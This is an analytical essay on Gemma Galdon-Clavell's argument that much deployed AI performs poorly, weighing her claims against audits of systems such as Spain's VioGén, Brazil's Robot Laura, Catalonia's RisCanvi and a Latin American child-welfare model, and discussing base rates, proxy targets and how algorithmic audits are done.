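# Gemma Galdon-Clavell's argument that much deployed AI does not work well

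## What Galdon-Clavell claims and why she thinks AI systems fail

Gemma Galdon-Clavell is a Spanish technology policy analyst and the founder of Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of a system's data, outputs, use and effects. She argues that much of the artificial intelligence already in use does not work well. She says public bodies and companies have adopted systems that learn from poor data, perform worse than their makers promised, and do the most harm to people who are unusual in some respect. Most of her examples are predictive systems, which score or rank people or cases, for example by producing a risk score for a police force or hospital to use. She also applies the argument to general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT.

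She came to the subject from the social sciences. Born in Mataró, near Barcelona, in 1976, she studied contemporary history and public management. According to Response-ability's *Building trust with algorithmic audits with Gemma Galdon Clavell*, the summary of a podcast interview, she began with an interest in public spaces, completed a doctorate on surveillance, security and urban policy in 2012, and then moved on to Eticas. She is a frequent columnist in the Spanish press, sat on the executive board of the left-wing party Podemos from 2014 to 2016, and co-founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors in 2022. She also has a commercial interest in the question. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, which gave her an award, describes her company Eticas.ai as a venture-backed maker of software that monitors AI systems. A widespread belief that AI is badly made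 would be good for that business, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence of her claims.

### The claim since 2021

In January 2021 the Barcelona newspaper La Vanguardia ran an interview with Galdon-Clavell under a headline that translates as "Artificial intelligence is very unintelligent". That September, La Marea reported, she told a seminar of Spain's Institute of Women that administrations were introducing very simple algorithms into very complex fields. She said the same system cannot measure the efficiency of supermarket staff and also serve a court or a school. At this stage she mostly complained that the software was too crude to register everything in a human situation.

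A year later she put more weight on the people who build and buy the systems. In Renaissance Numérique's *Actors' views* (2022), an interview with a French think tank, she said she firmly believed in what AI could bring but was frustrated to see "how badly we are doing it". The headline of her December 2023 interview in El País quoted her as saying that AI is "of very poor quality". Her essay for Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, is about bias, and its author's note mentions a 2025 award. More recently, discussing European data protection law in Catalunya Europa's *8M*, she said that organisations create roles to make sure their algorithms work properly, "but then they don't".

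These statements make different claims. The 2021 headline is out of date as a description of what general-purpose models can do. "Poor quality" criticizes how a system is built, and it can be true of a welfare office's scoring system however capable the best models have become, since the office may be running something old and simple. None of the statements gives the proportion of deployed systems that are bad. The newest version is also the most careful. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reviews a decade of Eticas's work in Latin America, Africa and Asia and reports that every system examined had concrete room for improvement. That claim is much weaker than "does not work", and it would probably be true of most software.

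### The majority-pattern explanation

Her explanation starts with how these systems learn. A developer gathers past examples, called training data, such as the CVs of employees who did well or scans of patients with a known disease. A learning procedure searches these examples for features that tend to occur with the outcome of interest. When a new person applies for the job or goes in for a scan, the system compares their features with the patterns it has found and produces a score.

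In the Context essay, Galdon-Clavell points out that a pattern is something that happens repeatedly, which in data about people means something a majority shares. People who resemble the majority receive scores based on many similar cases, while everyone else is scored on cases unlike their own and may well be scored wrongly. She calls these people outliers. She uses the word more broadly than statisticians, who mean a data point far from the rest, and who counts as an outlier depends on the setting. Someone with a majority skin colour may have a rare combination of symptoms, and a well-qualified applicant may have a gap in the CV or an uncommon name. From her own work she mentions women with Down syndrome, people in low-income neighbourhoods and victims of domestic violence. She also counts herself, because her grandparents were refugees and her mother had her at fourteen, and she doubts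 that she would have got as far if algorithms had been making the decisions.

An invented example shows how a good overall result can hide this. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. Suppose a system scores 1,000 people. Of these, 900 fit the pattern, and the system is right about 96% of them, which is 864 people. The remaining 100 do not fit, and the system is right about 60% of them, which is 60 people. Overall accuracy is then

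(864 + 60) / 1,000 = 92.4%.

A buyer who sees only the 92.4% cannot tell that the error rate is 4% for the majority and 40% for the outliers, or that 40 of the 76 mistakes affect a tenth of the people. Tuning the system for overall accuracy can widen the gap. Suppose an adjustment raises accuracy to 97% for the majority and lowers it to 52% for the outliers. The system now gets 873 + 52 = 925 people right, so overall accuracy rises to 92.5%, and a developer who watches only that number will keep the change.

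Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found a similar pattern in real hiring data from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. Across about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from 2017 to 2022, the overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. For mid-salary jobs, however, women were shortlisted at 0.786 times the rate of men, slightly below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a benchmark for adverse impact. For non-binary candidates the ratio was 0.295, though from a sample of only 285. These figures compare selection rates, whereas the invented example compared accuracy. The records contained nothing on candidates' skills or work experience, so they cannot show whether the system passed over better applicants. Agency staff also chose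 the search terms and reviewed the profiles by hand, so some of the gap may have little to do with the software.

The majority-pattern account is too strong if taken literally. Banks train systems to spot fraud, which is rare, and a system can learn a separate pattern for a small group if the training data contain enough examples of it. Outliers are at risk when the data contain too few examples of them and the features that predict the outcome for most people do not predict it for them. Galdon-Clavell's account fits those conditions well. They also occur in general-purpose models, since systems that operate in Spanish or Portuguese draw on training data dominated by English and Chinese, as Galdon-Clavell and Magaard note.

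Mozilla's *The AI problem we can't ignore* introduces her argument with the British A-level results of August 2020, a case that her point about outliers only partly explains. The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to calculate the grades on which university places depend. Its historical data reflected private schools' greater resources, and it disproportionately marked down state-school pupils while inflating private-school pupils' grades. A strong pupil at a school with a weak record is an outlier in her sense. But state-school pupils far outnumber private-school pupils in Britain, and the algorithm harmed them as a group mainly because its data accurately reflected past inequality, not because they were rare.

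Galdon-Clavell recognizes this second mechanism, saying in ASU News' *Eticas Foundation* (2023) that data reproduces, and often reinforces, the reduced chances some people have in the "offline" world. She does not usually separate it from the first, although developers should respond to the two differently. Collecting more examples of an under-represented group helps when the problem is too few examples, but not when there are already plenty and they record unfair treatment.

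At the 2021 seminar Ricardo Baeza, a professor at Pompeu Fabra University and a member of the Spanish government's AI council, granted that algorithms are biased in practice but said that the human decisions they replace are also noisy. Two judges, or one judge on two different days, may treat the same facts differently. According to La Marea, he cited a study in which an algorithm was more biased than judges but still did better overall because it was consistent. Its use could have cut crime by 25%, or sent fewer people to jail. This is a serious reply to anyone who compares AI with a perfect decision-maker, but it does less to address the concern about outliers. An applicant whom inconsistent humans misjudge may have better luck with the next employer, whereas a consistent system will make the same mistake wherever employers use it. Galdon-Clavell ends her essay with a similar point, about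 the girl who could beat the odds because nobody had set them in "algorithmic stone".

### Builders who do not know the field

In the interview with Renaissance Numérique, she also blamed failures on who is involved in design. She said that institutions keep asking engineers to "code a world that they don't understand", and that good algorithms require an understanding of society. In her account, technical staff settle technical questions without input from the people whom a system scores or, often, the policymakers responsible for it. She contrasted this with supermarkets, which hire marketing experts to find out how customers feel about shopping there. She said that designers of far more sensitive systems do no such research, and that their systems would be better if they did.

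That last step is plausible, but she supports it with her experience rather than a comparison of systems whose designers did and did not consult. There is better evidence for the narrower point that designers' assumptions end up in the software. In a Latin American child-welfare model that Eticas audited, Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted 40 variables describing mothers and 15 describing fathers. Information about the mother doubled the probability that a child would receive a high-risk prediction, while information about the father was associated with a lower probability. Somebody decided what data to collect and include before any search for patterns began.

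In the Catalunya Europa interview, she also argues that companies check how a system performs for the client and avoid obvious errors that would hurt the business, such as a lender's algorithm that refuses credit to women. She says they have no incentive to measure slower effects, such as the gradual exclusion of a group. If she is right, bad systems can stay in use for a long time without anyone acting in bad faith.

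### Three charges

When Galdon-Clavell says that AI does not work, she may mean any of three things. A system may miss its stated aim or perform worse than its makers advertise. It may work for most people but fail some. Or it may predict something very well, but not what its users care about, usually because it predicts a proxy target that is easier to measure.

Each charge needs its own evidence. To show that a system misses its aim, an auditor has to compare its predictions with what later happened, and preferably with what staff achieved without it. To show that it fails some people, the auditor needs results for each group. Neither check will reveal that a system has the wrong target, because its predictions may match the records for every group even if the records measure the wrong thing.

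The standard example of a wrong target is an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care, which researchers examined in 2019. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe it as "competently predicting the wrong thing". It forecast the cost of a patient's future care, but the health systems wanted to know who was ill. Checking only the accuracy of its cost forecasts would have revealed few problems. The health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A target closer to medical need would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

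The child-welfare model comes close to deserving all three charges. It scored 3.9 million children, and its users understood the score as a child's risk of harm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that it actually predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. This target was chosen from five candidates because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer severe abuses without entering such a programme, because there are too few places, a judge decides otherwise, or the agency never hears of them.

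The charge of overstated performance rests on two numbers, a reported "area under the ROC curve" of 0.94 and a detection rate of 73%. The first is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later separated than to a randomly chosen child who was not, but it is easy to misread as "94% accurate". The second is the share of children who were in fact separated that the model caught at the threshold that triggered alerts. Whether 73% is poor depends on how many of these children caseworkers would have found unaided, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't make that comparison. Their evidence therefore shows that the reported figure was misleading, but not that the model was useless.

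The model also had no basis for judging some children. Its developers left 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information on their parents, out of both training and testing, but the system still scored them every month.

### Whether bias can be a feature of something that does not work

In the Context essay, Galdon-Clavell writes that bias "is not a bug in AI systems. It's a feature." This is compatible with her claim that AI does not work, even though a feature is something that works as its makers built it, because the two statements judge AI by different standards. A biased hiring system may do well at what it was trained to do, which is to reproduce the regularities in past data, and still fail by the standards of the employer who wanted the best candidates or of the law that forbids discrimination.

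She plainly thinks something can be done about bias, although the word "feature" could suggest otherwise. She compares bias in AI with gravity in aircraft design, where gravity is the manufacturer's greatest single challenge and a plane that cannot deal with it is not a plane. Engineers cannot abolish gravity, so they design planes to overcome it. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence with real biases*, which draws on a regional report for which she wrote a background study, likewise argues that AI is not neutral but can be fair, given representative data, separate measurements for subgroups, independent audits and a way for people to seek redress. The comparison with gravity breaks down in one respect. A biased system serves most people adequately and its owner may never hear from the rest, whereas a plane that cannot handle gravity fails everyone on board and its manufacturer finds out at once.

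The majority-pattern explanation predicts systems that work well for most people. Galdon-Clavell accepts this when she writes that AI is "your friend" if you write, work and fall ill like most. The explanation therefore supports her charge that AI fails outliers, but it cannot by itself support the claim in the El País headline that AI is of very poor quality in general. For that, she has to rely on her other causes: simple software in complicated settings, builders who do not know the field, and owners who do not check.

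She has also raised a possibility that none of these causes covers, which is that the outcome a system is meant to predict may be impossible to predict. In 2022, explaining why Eticas had looked into VioGén, the Spanish police's risk score for domestic violence, she said that women rated "low-risk" kept becoming victims again. She wanted to know whether the system worked badly, the press had found exceptions, or such violence was impossible to predict. If an outcome can't be predicted, better data and more consultation will not fix the system, and the argument for not using it at all is stronger than the one she usually makes.

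## What audits of deployed systems have found

Eticas began looking into VioGén in 2017. The resulting audit seriously criticized how police use the score but could not determine whether domestic violence can be predicted at all, because Eticas never obtained the scores.

### VioGén

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports a violent partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form with 35 yes-or-no items, such as whether the man used a weapon. The software assigns a weight to each "yes", adds up the weights and converts the total into one of five risk levels: "unappreciated", low, medium, high or extreme. The level determines how much protection the police offer, and officers can raise it but not lower it. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the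 software as a rather simple statistical tool that would have become AI if machine learning had been added. The audit is therefore evidence about predictive systems broadly, not modern AI in particular.

Eticas contacted the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. It offered to audit the system from the inside, confidentially and for free. Officials welcomed the offer but did not accept it, and the ministry never granted a request for the data behind the system. Eticas does not report why. In 2021 it began an adversarial audit, which is done from outside without the owner's cooperation. It worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of survivors.

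The auditors interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, surveyed seven lawyers and spoke to two civil society representatives. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it in shock, soon after an assault, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About a third never learned their score. 48% judged their experience negatively, 32% had mixed views and 19% judged it positively. Eticas found the women through a support network and accepts that they do not represent everyone who reports violence. Still, the interviews point to a source of error that a study of stored data would miss. A frightened woman may misunderstand a question, and the software will then calculate her score from a wrong answer.

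The auditors took their figures from the judiciary's public records of women killed by partners or former partners. In the regions that use VioGén, 126 of the women killed between 2009 and 2019 had previously gone to the police. Of these, 55 had received a protection order, and Eticas counted the other 71 as cases that the system had missed. But judges grant protection orders, and the records do not include VioGén scores. They also leave out every woman whom the police protected and who survived, so they cannot be used to measure how often the system recognized serious danger.

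Eticas acknowledges that its data also reflect judges' decisions, but it concludes that murdered women without children "were systematically assigned lower risk scores". Its evidence is that 6 of 21 women without children had protection, compared with 48 of 100 with children. By a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap that large at least one time in ten. The gap is a reason to examine the real scores, but it does not establish that they are biased.

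The audit's criticism of the thresholds between risk levels is better supported. One of the system's developers wrote in a 2017 thesis that the distribution of cases should be proportional to the resources available for protection. Eticas goes too far when it infers that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the police have the resources to handle. The thesis describes fixed thresholds and no yearly quota, and the number of women rated medium or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021. But the principle in the thesis does mean that a "low risk" rating partly reflects a woman's priority relative to other cases, and she may easily take it as a forecast that she is safe.

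Officers kept VioGén's automatic score in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 thesis that Eticas cites. The ministry regards the scores as recommendations, but Eticas argues that officers keep them so often that the system is automated in practice. The figure is old, and officers may sometimes have kept a score because they agreed with it. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a case in which they accepted a wrong score. In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk, and the police sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Her death does not show how accurate the scores are overall, because even a good system will have some deaths among the tens of thousands of women it rates as low risk.

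The developers have published better figures than any outsider could produce. In 2019 the ministry added a separate scale for the risk of homicide, and the developers' 2020 study reported that it flagged 84% of the homicide cases and correctly cleared 60% of the others. Eticas writes that its findings do not challenge the scale's predictive capacity, but it objects that people who built VioGén, or who work for the ministry or the police, have done most of the research on it. It also points out that 73% of the women killed had never reported their partner and so never had a score. That limits how many deaths any such system can prevent, however accurate.

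### Robot Laura

Eticas had much better access to Robot Laura, a system that warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. Eticas audited the system for the Inter-American Development Bank (*Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica*, 2021). Laura's developers trained it on about 121,000 hospital attendances. It uses vital signs, age, sex and details of the stay to estimate the risk that a patient will die in hospital.

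The auditors compared Laura's predictions with what happened to 2,867 adult patients. Laura had flagged 398 of the 421 who died, or 95%. It had also flagged 420 patients who left hospital alive, so slightly under half of the patients it flagged died. Some of those 420 may have survived because staff responded to the alarm, but the records don't distinguish them from patients who were never in danger.

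This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that deployed AI does not work. The audit report also cites a 2020 study in which the best machine-learning model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.961, compared with 0.697 for a standard hospital warning score. Evidence that patients benefit is weaker. In a study of 60 patients with infections, the average time before staff attended to them fell from 305 to 280 minutes after a hospital installed Laura, but the time until staff prescribed antibiotics did not change significantly.

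The audit's main criticism is that Laura underestimates the risk to women aged 18 to 39, but this is based on very few cases. Laura missed one of 12 deaths among these women and one of 20 among men of the same age. The auditors also point out that only 11 of the 28 young women whom Laura flagged died, compared with 19 of the 28 young men. This means Laura raised more false alarms about young women, which is evidence that it overestimates their risk. Among women aged 40 to 59, it missed 4 of 52 deaths, against 2 of 60 for men, which fits the criticism better but is still a small sample. Galdon Clavell and Magaard repeated the finding in 2026 as percentages, without the counts.

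### RisCanvi

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or be violent. Staff assess prisoners every six months on 43 factors, and the result goes into the reports that judges read when they consider parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that a Catalan justice official confirmed that nobody had audited RisCanvi externally in its first eleven years. Two audits appeared in 2024.

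Eticas audited RisCanvi, an algorithm used in Catalan prisons, from the outside. Desmarais (2024) reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* that Eticas interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists and used public data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015. In *Automating (In)Justice*, a summary of the results, Eticas concludes that RisCanvi is neither reliable nor fair, that its risk factors correlate in arbitrary ways, and that staff change fewer than 5% of its results. The summary includes no error rates. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist who led RisCanvi's development, told Desmarais that the tool reduces mistakes in releasing prisoners and has changed substantially since 2015.

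The other auditor, the Spanish data company Dribia Data Research, had official records, and its figures are more damaging. Its *Informe Tiresias* (2024) reports that the full version of RisCanvi gave a high-risk rating to only 19% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend and 28% of those who reoffended violently. A shorter screening version gave that rating to none of the prisoners who later broke the terms of a sentence. Dribia counts a medium rating as a miss, which makes the results look worse than they might to a prison officer who takes medium ratings seriously. It attributes the misses partly to thresholds that keep false alarms low. But a newer kind of model that it trained could identify roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the reoffenders with no more false alarms. This is good support for Galdon-Clavell's view that institutions keep using systems that are worse than they need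 to be.

Dribia Data Research largely disagrees with Eticas on discrimination. It found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, although the screening version more often underestimated the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30. According to Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit* (2024), Eticas's complaint is about prisoners from difficult backgrounds, and Dribia's comparison by sex, age and nationality does not settle it.

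Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had not done one or because the last one had expired.

### Rare events and false alarms

Most of these systems try to predict something uncommon, so their accuracy is easy to misunderstand. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and the test is right for 90% of the ill and 90% of the well. It raises an alarm for 18 of the ill patients and 98 of the 980 well ones, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, about 16%, are right. A system that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate, compared with 90% for the test, but it would be useless because it would miss every ill patient.

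The cause is the base rate, or how common the event is among the people scored. When the event is rare, even a small error rate among the many people who don't experience it produces more false alarms than there are real cases. The table shows the same calculation for the audited systems.

| System and event | Base rate | Share of real cases flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
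| Invented test, illness | 2% | 90% | 15% |
| Robot Laura, death in hospital | 15% | 95% | 49% |
| RisCanvi (full version), violent reoffending | about 5% | 28% | about 13% |
| Child-welfare model, separation from family | 0.3% | 73% | about 4% |
| VioGén's homicide scale, killing by partner | at most 0.03% | 84% | about 0.06% |

The last three results in the right-hand column are estimates. The one for VioGén, that about one flagged woman in 1,600 would be killed, assumes that the scale works as well on all reports of violence as it did in the developers' study. The figure in that study was much higher, 19%, which implies that about a tenth of its cases were homicides. The proportion among real reports is hundreds of times smaller. In the first half of 2021, Spain had 70,723 police reports of partner violence and 21 killings.

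A system can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. The Latin American child-welfare model flags the 5% of children with the highest scores, and this group includes 73% of the children whom the authorities later separate from their families. Picking the same number of children at random would find only 5% of them. Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to. An unneeded supportive visit from a social worker does a family little harm, but keeping someone in prison because of a false alarm does that person great harm.

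Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that performance claims "collapse under prevalence analysis", where prevalence means the base rate. Their example is the child-welfare model's area under the ROC curve of 0.94, which they say was inflated because separations are rare. Rarity alone does not inflate this measure, because it compares a separated child with one who was not separated, regardless of how many there are of each. Rarity also does not lower the 73% detection rate that they contrast with the 0.94. It lowers the share of alarms that are correct, which they do not report, so the numbers they chose do not illustrate the base-rate problem.

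### Audits in the Global South

In the same paper, Galdon Clavell and Magaard report finding fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over a decade, or roughly ten to fifteen by the strictest definition. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. The Eticas Foundation published the paper, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard ask funders in it to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, so it is not a neutral source. That makes the few audits by others that they cite useful.

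Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires examined a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, and found contamination in its training data. The law allowed officials in Buenos Aires to use a facial recognition system only to search for people on a list of fugitives, but court-appointed experts found that they had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. Three academic audits in India found that commercial face and speech recognition performed much worse on Indian users than on Western benchmarks. The Indian results fit Galdon-Clavell's account of people poorly represented in training data, while the Buenos Aires case is explained by officials' misuse of the system.

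The child-welfare model shows how such gaps arise. Its developers left some groups of children out of training, but the model still scored them. Many migrant children lack a national identification number and so are probably under-represented in the records. The model gave high-risk scores to citizens 1.62 times as often as to foreign children, though the auditors thought migrant children might well be in more danger. The developers had removed indigenous status from the model, but indigenous children still received higher scores than others, since other information about a family can carry much the same signal. These are differences in predicted risk, and without the true rates of harm in each group, nobody can say how much of each difference is error.

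All these systems predict a proxy for what their users want to know. Laura predicts death because hospitals record it reliably, though doctors want to know about deterioration, which is closely related. For VioGén, Eticas notes that historical data contain rearrests and reconvictions rather than violence itself, so unreported attacks are missing. The proxy is furthest from the real target in the child-welfare model, which gives its highest scores to children who resemble the agency's past cases and may not be the ones in most danger.

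### How systems come to be audited

Auditors did not choose these systems at random. Eticas examined VioGén because it already had concerns about the system. Galdon-Clavell told El Periódico (2021) that RisCanvi could contribute to socio-economic discrimination, almost three years before her organisation published its audit. When the authorities announced the child-welfare model, Eticas publicly warned that it would work as a detector of poverty. If auditors look where they expect problems, they will find a higher proportion of bad systems than exists overall.

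Selection may also leave some of the worst systems out of the published record, because owners who expect an embarrassing result can refuse access or withhold a finished report. Laura's makers took part voluntarily because they thought an audit would help them improve the product, according to the Inter-American Development Bank. The teams behind thirteen projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region likewise shared documents, code and data with Eticas for lighter assessments. But the authorities in the Indian state of Telangana refused Amnesty International access, and the bodies that commissioned the child-welfare audit received it in March 2020 and never released it.

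Galdon Clavell and Magaard report problems in every system they examined, ranging from weak data protection to a misleading target. To estimate what share of deployed AI fails, researchers would need to draw a random sample from a complete register of systems and decide in advance what counts as failure. No such register exists even for Latin America's public sector, where the researchers who listed the 234 algorithms often could not find out whether one was still in use.

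## Why she concludes that AI should be audited

Galdon-Clavell's case for auditing starts from the fact that nobody knows what share of deployed AI systems are bad. A public body or company that buys a predictive system usually cannot tell whether it is any good, and the people the system scores may not know it exists. The supplier is in the best position to find out, but has little reason to look for faults and even less to publish them. She concludes that somebody independent of the supplier has to measure how the system performs.

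Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits* reports on a conference that Eticas hosted in Barcelona. Divij Joshi, a researcher at University College London, said there that public bodies that buy AI systems often have no documentation for them, or so much that no one can make sense of it. Intellectual property rights may also prevent these bodies from inspecting the systems. Galdon-Clavell added that developers rarely record why they made their choices, so auditors can't trace how a finished model came about.

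Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum write in *Community-led AI Audits* that an outside auditor helps to remove the "misaligned incentives" of developers who report on themselves. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for a good one, so sellers have less reason to offer it. If the AI market works the same way, careful suppliers would benefit from audits too.

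This reasoning supports independent measurement, but an audit is only one way to get it. At the same conference, Jat Singh of the University of Cambridge described an Australian case in which a supplier's intellectual property rights kept officials from examining a welfare decision. The government of New South Wales then wrote a disclosure requirement into its tenders. Such a requirement works for a large buyer that knows what to ask for, but it does less for a small town council or for the people a system scores, who have no say in the contract.

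### Seatbelts and audits before sale

In her 2022 interview with Renaissance Numérique, Galdon-Clavell compared audits to seatbelts, which she called fixes that make an innovation better and more usable. She said current AI systems were like cars without seatbelts or brakes. She proposed requiring an audit, with public results, before any AI system reaches the market. She described audits as one part of the regulation needed.

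An audit only finds out what is wrong, so it is more like a crash test than a seatbelt, which protects a passenger directly. The seatbelt comparison fits better if the auditor also helps with repairs, as Galdon-Clavell thinks the auditor should. She set out her method in *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2024), which she wrote for the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. According to the checklist, algorithmic auditors differ from financial auditors because they propose solutions and monitor whether the owner adopts them. This makes an audit more useful but less independent, since the auditors judge a system they helped to change.

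An audit before sale also comes too early to observe how police officers or nurses will use a system. The checklist addresses this with follow-up audits, but it sets no pass mark, which is a harder problem. Auditors who follow it consider a system's impact, whether its use is proportionate, whether affected people took part in the design and how they can seek redress, but two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts. Speakers at the Barcelona conference agreed that no standard method existed. One of them, the digital rights academic Michael Veale, warned against leaving social and political choices to the bodies that write technical standards. Lawmakers who made market access depend on an audit would have to decide who makes those choices.

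### From the choice of data to the human decision

Galdon-Clavell calls her method a socio-technical audit. She told Computer Weekly that it runs from when someone chooses the training data to when a person handles the algorithm's decision.

The auditor begins with a "model card", a summary of the system's purpose, data, variables, objective and known results for different groups. The auditor then maps the system, separating the model from the software around it and from the whole process in which people use it, and looks for errors at each step information passes through. The world becomes data, the data stand for a population, the developer draws a sample and turns it into variables, and the model finds patterns and makes predictions. People use the predictions to make decisions, which change the world. With VioGén, errors can enter through the questionnaire, near the beginning of this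 chain, and through the officer's decision, near the end.

The auditor also tests the results for groups at risk of discrimination. Galdon Clavell suggests starting with the difference and the ratio between two groups' rates. If a system wrongly rejects 2% of men and 4% of women, the difference is only two percentage points, but the ratio is 2, so women are twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. If the rates were 40% and 42%, the difference would be the same but the ratio would be only 1.05. An auditor who calculated only one of these numbers could miss a serious gap or exaggerate a small one.

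*The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives an example of what a test of outputs alone can miss. An employer's hiring algorithm favours some groups, and the employer adjusts the scores afterwards until the groups' results look balanced. American federal law forbids changing scores on the basis of protected characteristics such as race or sex, but only an auditor who examined how the employer produced the results would notice the adjustment.

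The longer method also has a weakness: many of the checklist's questions are about whether a document or procedure exists, so an owner with excellent paperwork could answer them well while running a poor system. Other questions cover error rates and comparisons with alternatives, which bear most directly on whether a system works.

### When the owner refuses access

An adversarial audit starts from what outsiders can observe. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) describes several methods, and the choice among them depends mainly on whether the public can use the system directly.

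Auditors can study a website or app by scraping, which means sending many queries under different conditions and recording the answers. They can also create test accounts, or "sock puppets", that differ in one respect, such as the user's apparent age, and compare what each account receives. Eticas used both methods on YouTube and TikTok. Test accounts lack the browsing history of real users, and the platform may detect them and treat them differently. These methods may also be illegal in some countries.

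Real users can donate their data instead. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and they can pass it to an auditor. Donated data reflect real use, but volunteers are seldom a representative sample. For systems the public cannot try out, such as a police risk score, auditors have to rely on interviews and on public records of what happened to the people scored.

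Much of this depends on organisations that affected people already trust. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe an audit, still in progress in January 2025, of whether ride-hailing apps charge more or offer worse service near Roma settlements in Spain. Official records do not show where many of the settlements are, so Eticas used a map from Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a charity that has worked with Roma communities for years. Eticas also worked through an association that supports people with Down syndrome to recruit participants with the condition for an audit of Azul, an insurer's tool that estimates a customer's age, smoking status and body mass index from a webcam image.

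The guide says that adversarial audits identify possible problems and help regulators and the public ask the right questions, but do not aim to assess a whole system conclusively. Some of Eticas's conclusions about VioGén and RisCanvi are stronger than its own guide would support.

### Making agreement as much work as disagreement

Some of Galdon-Clavell's remedies concern the people who use a system. She told Renaissance Numérique that police officers have to justify changing a VioGén score but not accepting it. Overworked officers will therefore tend to accept a score even when they disagree with it. Her "easy fix" is to require a written report in both cases and give officers time to write it. The officer would then take responsibility for the decision, using the score as one input.

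This rule would remove the extra work that now discourages disagreement, and it would cost little compared with rebuilding the software. She cites no trial of it. Officers might paste the same sentence into every report, or keep accepting scores for fear of being blamed if they lower a woman's protection or overstretch their colleagues by raising it. She also says that human review can bring bias back into a system, so more disagreement would not necessarily mean better decisions. The ministry could first test the rule in some police stations and compare how often officers there change scores and what happens to the women afterwards.

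### An audit with too little data

Even an owner who is willing to be audited may not have the data an auditor needs. This is the main lesson of *Auditing Algorithms* (2020), a paper by Galdon-Clavell and four colleagues about the app REM!X. Alpha Health, a team at the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica, had built REM!X as a prototype wellbeing app. It asked users how they felt and how they wanted to feel, then suggested activities, giving priority to the most popular ones.

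Martín Zamorano, Galdon Clavell and colleagues (2020) give the full results in *Ethics Audit*. Eticas first advised Alpha Health to collect less personal data, and the company removed location, gender, age and education, among other things. This protected users' privacy and prevented the app from using gender directly. But other information may be closely related to gender, and without that data the auditors could no longer check whether men and women received different suggestions.

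The auditors had planned to sort users into groups, choose measures of bias and compare the results. Instead they read the app's suggestions, interviewed its developers and went through 206 comments in Google's app store, guessing the commenters' gender from names and photographs. One suggestion, illustrated with a picture of a woman's hands, was to paint one's nails. The auditors could not tell whether the app showed it more often to women.

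The auditors found no direct evidence of discrimination and judged the risk to be low. That conclusion was reasonable for an app that recommended yoga and horse riding, but a lack of direct evidence would be a poor basis for clearing a system that grants loans or parole. For future projects, they recommended collecting protected characteristics during testing, even if the finished product will not keep them, and running trials with more than 200 people. A company that follows this advice has to hold some sensitive data to show that it does not discriminate.

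### Eticas's interest in the conclusion

Galdon-Clavell's company sells monitoring software called ITACA, according to Mozilla, and would gain customers if the law required audits. Her argument could still be right, and some evidence for it comes from others, such as Dribia Data Research's figures on RisCanvi. Eticas has also published results that do not fit its founder's general claim, including Robot Laura's high detection rate.

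Besides the motive to exaggerate, an auditing firm has an interest in being gentle with each client, who might otherwise hire someone else. Alpha Health chose its auditor and wrote the foreword to a largely favourable audit, and two of its staff co-wrote the 2020 paper. To guard against lenient or superficial audits, Galdon-Clavell wants every audit to produce a public report, and she told Computer Weekly that adversarial audits by outsiders could expose box-ticking. Publication is hard to secure without a law, as the unreleased child-welfare audit shows. A regulator that assigned auditors to suppliers would address the conflict of interest more directly.

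ITACA is also in tension with her method, because a client that buys only the software gets only part of the audit she argues for. The software can recalculate error rates for each group every day, but it cannot check whether a woman understood a police questionnaire.

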